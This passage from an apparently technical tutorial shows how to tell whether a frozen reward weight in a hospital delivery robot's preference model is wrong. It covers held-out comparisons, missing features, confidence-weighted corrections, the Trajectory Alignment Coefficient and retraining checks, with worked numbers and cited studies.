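| 3 more progress, 2 more contact risk | 3 − 6 = −3 | Refuse | 3w − 2 < 0, so w < 0.67 |
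| 3 more progress, 2.5 less smoothness | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 | Accept | 3w − 2.5 > 0, so w > 0.83 |

With the contact weight frozen, no progress weight satisfies both conditions. Freeing the contact weight resolves the conflict. For example, with a progress weight of 1, any contact weight below −1.5 fits both answers.

Freeing smoothness would also work. The weights (1/3, 1/3, −1) keep contact at −1 and lead to the same routes as (1, 1, −3). The contradiction shows that the ratio of the contact weight to the smoothness weight is wrong, but not which of the two frozen weights is wrong. The operator has to decide which one to change based on how each value was chosen.

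### Noisy answers and held-out comparisons

Real answers are noisy, so a wrong freeze usually causes a poor fit rather than a contradiction. Suppose the staff member judges each shortcut 100 times, in different parts of the hospital, and answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from their own weights. They accept the contact shortcut about 5 times and the rough one about 62 times. The operator fits one model with the contact weight frozen and another with it free, then tests both on 40 new answers, 20 for each shortcut. This time the staff member accepts the contact shortcut once and the rough one 12 times.

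| Model | Progress weight | Contact weight | Predicted acceptance, contact shortcut | Predicted acceptance, rough shortcut | Misfit on the new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact frozen | 0.52 | −1 | 39% | 28% | 28.3 |
| Contact free | 1.00 | −2.97 | 5% | 62% | 17.4 |

The misfits differ by 10.8, so the new answers are about e^10.8, or 49,000, times as probable under the freed model as under the frozen one. The frozen model does slightly worse than guessing 50% every time, which would give a misfit of 27.7. It always rates the contact shortcut as the more acceptable of the two, because 3w − 2 is greater than 3w − 2.5 for every w.

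The test needs new answers because the freed model has one more parameter to adjust, so it can always fit the original answers at least as well as the frozen one. If the frozen value is right, the extra parameter mostly fits noise, and the freed model tends to do slightly worse on new answers.

Freezing weights also fixes how consistently the model predicts the person will answer. Someone with weights of (2, 2, −2) agrees with the frozen exchange rate but answers more consistently than (1, 1, −1) predicts. Freeing the contact weight might improve the fit for that reason alone. The operator can avoid this false alarm by letting a scale factor multiply the whole reward in both models. In the example above, the frozen model's best fit with a scale factor gives both shortcuts the same 33.5% chance, and the new answers are still about 2,400 times as probable under the freed model.

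### When a good fit proves nothing

A frozen model can fit very well and still have the wrong contact weight. Comparisons in empty corridors provide no evidence about that weight, and neither do comparisons in which contact risk varies only in proportion to progress. In the example with two units of contact risk for every three of progress, the weights (−1/3, 1, −1) predict every answer as well as the true weights do.

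The operator can check whether the test could have detected an error by refitting the tunable weights at several values of the frozen contact weight and comparing the misfits. If the misfit hardly changes between −0.3 and −10, the data contain almost no evidence about the frozen value.

Comparisons in which only the frozen features differ give better evidence, because changing the tunable weights cannot compensate for the error. Suppose a detour is as fast as the usual route, has one unit less contact risk and is two units less smooth. At the frozen weights the detour is worth 1 − 2 = −1, and the model predicts that the staff member will accept it 27% of the time. At the staff member's own weights it is worth 3 − 2 = 1, and the predicted acceptance rate is 73%. If they accept seven of ten such detours, their answers are about 55 times as probable with a contact weight of −3 as with −1.

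### Telling a wrong weight from a missing feature

Freeing a weight does not help if the reward lacks the feature the person cares about. Suppose the staff member accepts the contact shortcut by day but refuses it at night, when patients are asleep. The day and night shortcuts have the same progress, smoothness and contact risk, so every setting of the three weights gives them the same value. The frozen model, the freed model and a model with every weight free all fail equally to account for the staff member's different choices.

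A model that still fits badly with every parameter free may be missing a feature, but the answers could also be noisy. Repeating the questions helps to distinguish the two. If the staff member reliably says yes by day and no at night, noise is a poor explanation. Pooling the answers of people who disagree produces a similar pattern, so the operator should fit a separate model to each person's answers before adding a feature.

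*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of faulty reward. A misweighted reward includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative importance. A reward with an ontological error uses the wrong quantities to measure the right concept, and one with a scope error measures the concept over too limited an area. A contact weight frozen at the wrong value is an example of misweighting. If the robot's contact sensor covers only its front bumper, the reward has a scope error, and changing the weight on the sensor's readings will not reveal a collision at the side.

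Repairing the features needs a different method. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system in which a language model edits a robot's features after a spoken correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The model can add a missing feature, widen a narrow one (from laptops to all electronics) or remove an irrelevant one. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations.

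In a comparison with FLEX, an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 in a navigation task where a feature was missing, but 0.59 where an existing feature was too narrow. The scores rate the resulting behaviour from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). FLEX assumes that a correction shows which features matter, not how much they matter. If contact risk is already a feature, a complaint that the robot gives too little weight to collisions falls outside that assumption, so the operator still has to check that feature's weight.

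### Learning less from corrections that fit poorly

A robot can also estimate whether its features explain a person's feedback at all. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, the robot estimates a confidence, β, along with the reward weights. The weight vector has a fixed length, so β alone represents how closely the person's behaviour follows the reward. If β is low for every possible weight vector, the robot probably can't represent what the person wants.

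For pushes on a robot arm, the researchers use a quicker estimate:

β = k / (2λ(|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the dimension of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table pushes almost straight down, so u is similar to u* and β is high. Someone trying to straighten the cup may also lower it a little, but a much smaller push would have lowered it by the same amount, so β is low.

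From earlier examples of both kinds, the robot converts β into a probability q that its features explain the push. It then multiplies the ordinary update by q:

w ← w + α·q·d

where α is the learning rate and d is the change in features. A well-explained push has nearly its full effect, and a poorly explained one has almost none.

Twelve people tested this on a real robot arm, correcting either a feature the robot knew about or one it did not. Estimating β brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the target than always using the full update when the robot lacked the feature, but there was no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with this method, though they didn't rate the robot as better at completing the task.

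Applied to a frozen contact weight, this method would keep the error from distorting the progress weight, but it wouldn't correct the contact weight. It can also miss the error when another feature seems to explain the feedback. In a separate test, people showed the arm how to keep a cup away from their bodies, although the robot had no feature for that distance. Some of their movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Similarly, if changing the progress weight can reproduce the effect of a wrong contact weight, the feedback will look well explained.

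Low confidence may also come from a wrong model of how people behave. Participants who had to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, whereas the best path under the robot's reward went straight down and stayed there, so their demonstrations looked poor even though the robot had the right feature. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the person. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the learned reward. Under further assumptions, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. In the paper's experiments, the reward error fell consistently as the model improved.

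### Does a measure of agreement help people tune weights?

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is a simple measure of how well a reward function matches a set of preferences. Without ties, it is

TAC = (pairs ranked as the person ranks them − pairs ranked the other way) / all pairs

TAC runs from −1 to 1, and multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change it. For the staff member's 200 answers above, the highest possible TAC is 0.33 with the contact weight frozen at −1 and 0.57 with that weight free to change.

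*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tested whether the TAC helps people design rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tuned eight weights for a simulated lunar lander to match an expert's preferences. All eleven saw the total reward their weights gave each trajectory, and six also saw the TAC. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. The six who saw the TAC also reported about 30% less mental workload, though they changed their weights nearly as often as the others (44 times on average, compared with 50).

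Every weight was tunable in that study. A second experiment, in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, was a constrained edit. The researchers learned only the weight on progress along the track and fixed all the others. They used 1,429 comparisons, each favouring the car with the shorter lap time. They fitted the weight with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and with Soft-TAC, a smooth version of TAC that largely ignores pairs the reward gets badly wrong.

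| Reward | Progress weight | Average lap time (s) | Incomplete laps, out of 552 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 | 5.0 |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 0.5 | 277.7 | 11.0 |
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 | 1.2 |

The Bradley–Terry loss halved the weight on progress even though every comparison favoured the faster lap. Some pairs that the reward ranked wrongly pulled the weight down as strongly as the other pairs pushed it up. Lap times determined the labels, so these pairs were not human labelling errors. Perhaps the fixed weights were wrong, or the features could not represent the ranking, but the researchers did not free those weights to find out.

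Soft-TAC produced the better driver here, but ignoring persistent disagreements can also hide a wrongly frozen value. The paper proves that label errors don't change Soft-TAC's best reward, assuming some available reward matches every correct preference. Freezing a parameter at the wrong value can make that assumption false, as it does for the two shortcuts. An operator should therefore look at the pairs that a fit gets wrong before choosing a loss that gives them less weight.

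### Why the policy needs retraining

A reward function that predicts preferences well can still lead to bad behaviour. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports learned rewards that scored highly on held-out preferences but produced poor policies. The rewards also ranked those policies above ones trained on the true reward, even though the reward model could observe every feature the preferences depended on. Training a policy takes it into situations that the comparisons did not cover, where a wrong weight may matter much more.

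In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap after retuning weights. A language model had written many reward functions for racing cleanly, some of which produced poor drivers. The researchers took two of these, kept their terms and adjusted only the weights to match the best reward function the system had produced. On a varied set of stored races, both retuned rewards correlated almost perfectly with that function.

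They then trained new drivers on two retuned rewards. One produced a better driver. The other led to better finishing positions but more collisions than the best reward function did. Two cases are far too few to show how often retuning works, but the second is a reason not to judge an edit by its correlation with a good reward. Small differences on stored races can matter a great deal once a driver trains on the reward.

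Ma and colleagues also measured how well the TAC predicts which of two rewards will produce the preferred driver. Its predictions were clearly better than guessing only when it was calculated from about 100 preferences, more than twice as many as their system collected in a run. A high score on a dozen comparisons is therefore weak evidence that an edit will work.

### Checking an edit

These results suggest a procedure for an edit that changes the delivery robot's progress weight and freezes the other two.

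1. Set aside some of the comparisons, including ones that trade contact against smoothness at equal progress. Fit the progress weight to the rest, and treat an extreme value or a change of sign as a warning.
2. On the comparisons set aside, test the frozen model against one with the contact weight free and one with every weight free. If only the frozen model does badly, suspect a frozen value. If all three do badly, look for a missing feature, noise or disagreement between people.
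3. Retrain the policy or rerun the planner with the frozen model. The freed models are only for diagnosis at this stage.
4. Measure contact and smoothness directly, on the same deliveries before and after the edit. Count serious collisions separately from the average. If 300 simulated deliveries produce none, the true rate is probably below 1%, which may not be low enough.
5. Keep the freeze, replace it with a bound or unfreeze the parameter.

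It makes sense to keep the contact weight frozen if freeing it does not improve the predictions and the measured outcomes are acceptable. If the comparisons never varied contact, only the outcomes and the original reasons for the value support keeping it. An operator may also keep a value that the hospital chose for safety, even if the staff's preferences contradict it, but should then leave the conflicting comparisons out of the fit.

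A bound suits a penalty that may become stricter but not weaker. If the hospital requires a contact weight of −1 or lower, the fit can move the weight to −2.97 for this staff member, but must stop at −1 for someone whose own weight is −0.3.

Unfreezing the parameter is reasonable if its value was only a guess and the comparisons contain enough evidence to replace it. The operator then also has to refit the progress weight, because 0.52 only made sense as compensation for the old contact penalty of −1. If contact changed to −3 and progress stayed at 0.52, the robot would still refuse the rough shortcut that the staff member accepts.
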